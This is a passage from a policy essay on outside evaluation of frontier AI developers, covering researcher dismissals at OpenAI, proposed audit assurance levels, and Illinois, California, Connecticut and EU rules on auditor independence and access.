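Either way, the dismissals could make outside evaluations less informative. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators at OpenAI may learn less from its staff, even with contractual access to every system. AFP's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that the researchers also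 feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with outside auditors. OpenAI said it remained committed to that work and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

A good contract would specify what employees may tell an evaluator and protect those who follow the rules. Without these terms, employees can say less without the report showing it, so readers may never discover that an evaluation has failed.

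### What the standards would change

The developers' own proposals let them set most of these terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which outsiders can support "where appropriate". It suggests that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, contribute expertise and make the methods more independent. These assessments can be useful, but a developer that decides when one is appropriate can avoid any that it expects to go badly.

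*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The first is the best of current practice, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. At the fourth, they could rule out any deception by the company that would significantly affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

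The scale is useful because a company could call its model "independently audited" at any of the four levels. The scale also implies that even an auditor with no financial ties to a developer cannot yet rule out serious deception. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work if developers followed the paper's recommendations. That is a reason to examine those recommendations carefully, but it does not affect the distinction between the levels.

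| Proposal | What it would secure | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Enough access, time and computing power, control over methods and presentation, and recusal of shareholders | Whether the developer invites a critical evaluator back |
| Frontier Model Forum | Common practices for developers that use outside assessors | When to use one, which is up to the developer |
| Brundage and colleagues | Disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent shopping for an auditor, and waiting periods between jobs | How to pay auditors without making them depend on the developer |
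| Charnock and colleagues | Continuous access, detailed reports at least every three months, and editorial control for evaluators | What happens if a developer ends a voluntary arrangement |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Compulsory fees, and evaluators that the developer does not choose | Who will set up the institutions |

### What the law requires

Laws can regulate what a developer discloses, what procedure it follows, or who controls the evaluation. The laws passed so far mostly regulate disclosure and procedure.

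| Rule | What it requires | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year | Disclosure and procedure, with some limits on who can be the auditor |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Organisations that want to act as official verifiers must obtain a state designation by 2028, but developers need not use them | Procedure, on the evaluators' side |
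| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models | Procedure |

The Illinois law comes closest to making outside audits routine, but the auditor has to check whether the developer complied with the relevant section of the law. Such an audit could have the same weakness as Good Laboratory Practice, because a developer might follow its published framework exactly even though the framework's tests could not detect the danger. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies. Much will depend on how Illinois interprets this, since the developer still hires the auditor.

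In California, a designation will show readers that an evaluator has demonstrated its expertise, independence and documented methods to the state. This could make it harder to pass off a friendly consultant as an independent verifier. But a developer that expects a bad report can legally choose not to get one.

Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state will approve up to five verifiers, and a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This may attract companies that would otherwise avoid evaluation. It also makes a favourable result more valuable to them, so it matters more that they cannot choose a lenient verifier.

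The European Union may go further by giving its regulators control over access. Its AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules specifying those means. Under the draft, regulators could obtain a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), inspect the systems it runs on, and demand any level of access the developer gives its own employees. A developer could then no longer keep the European Commission's evaluators out simply by not inviting them.
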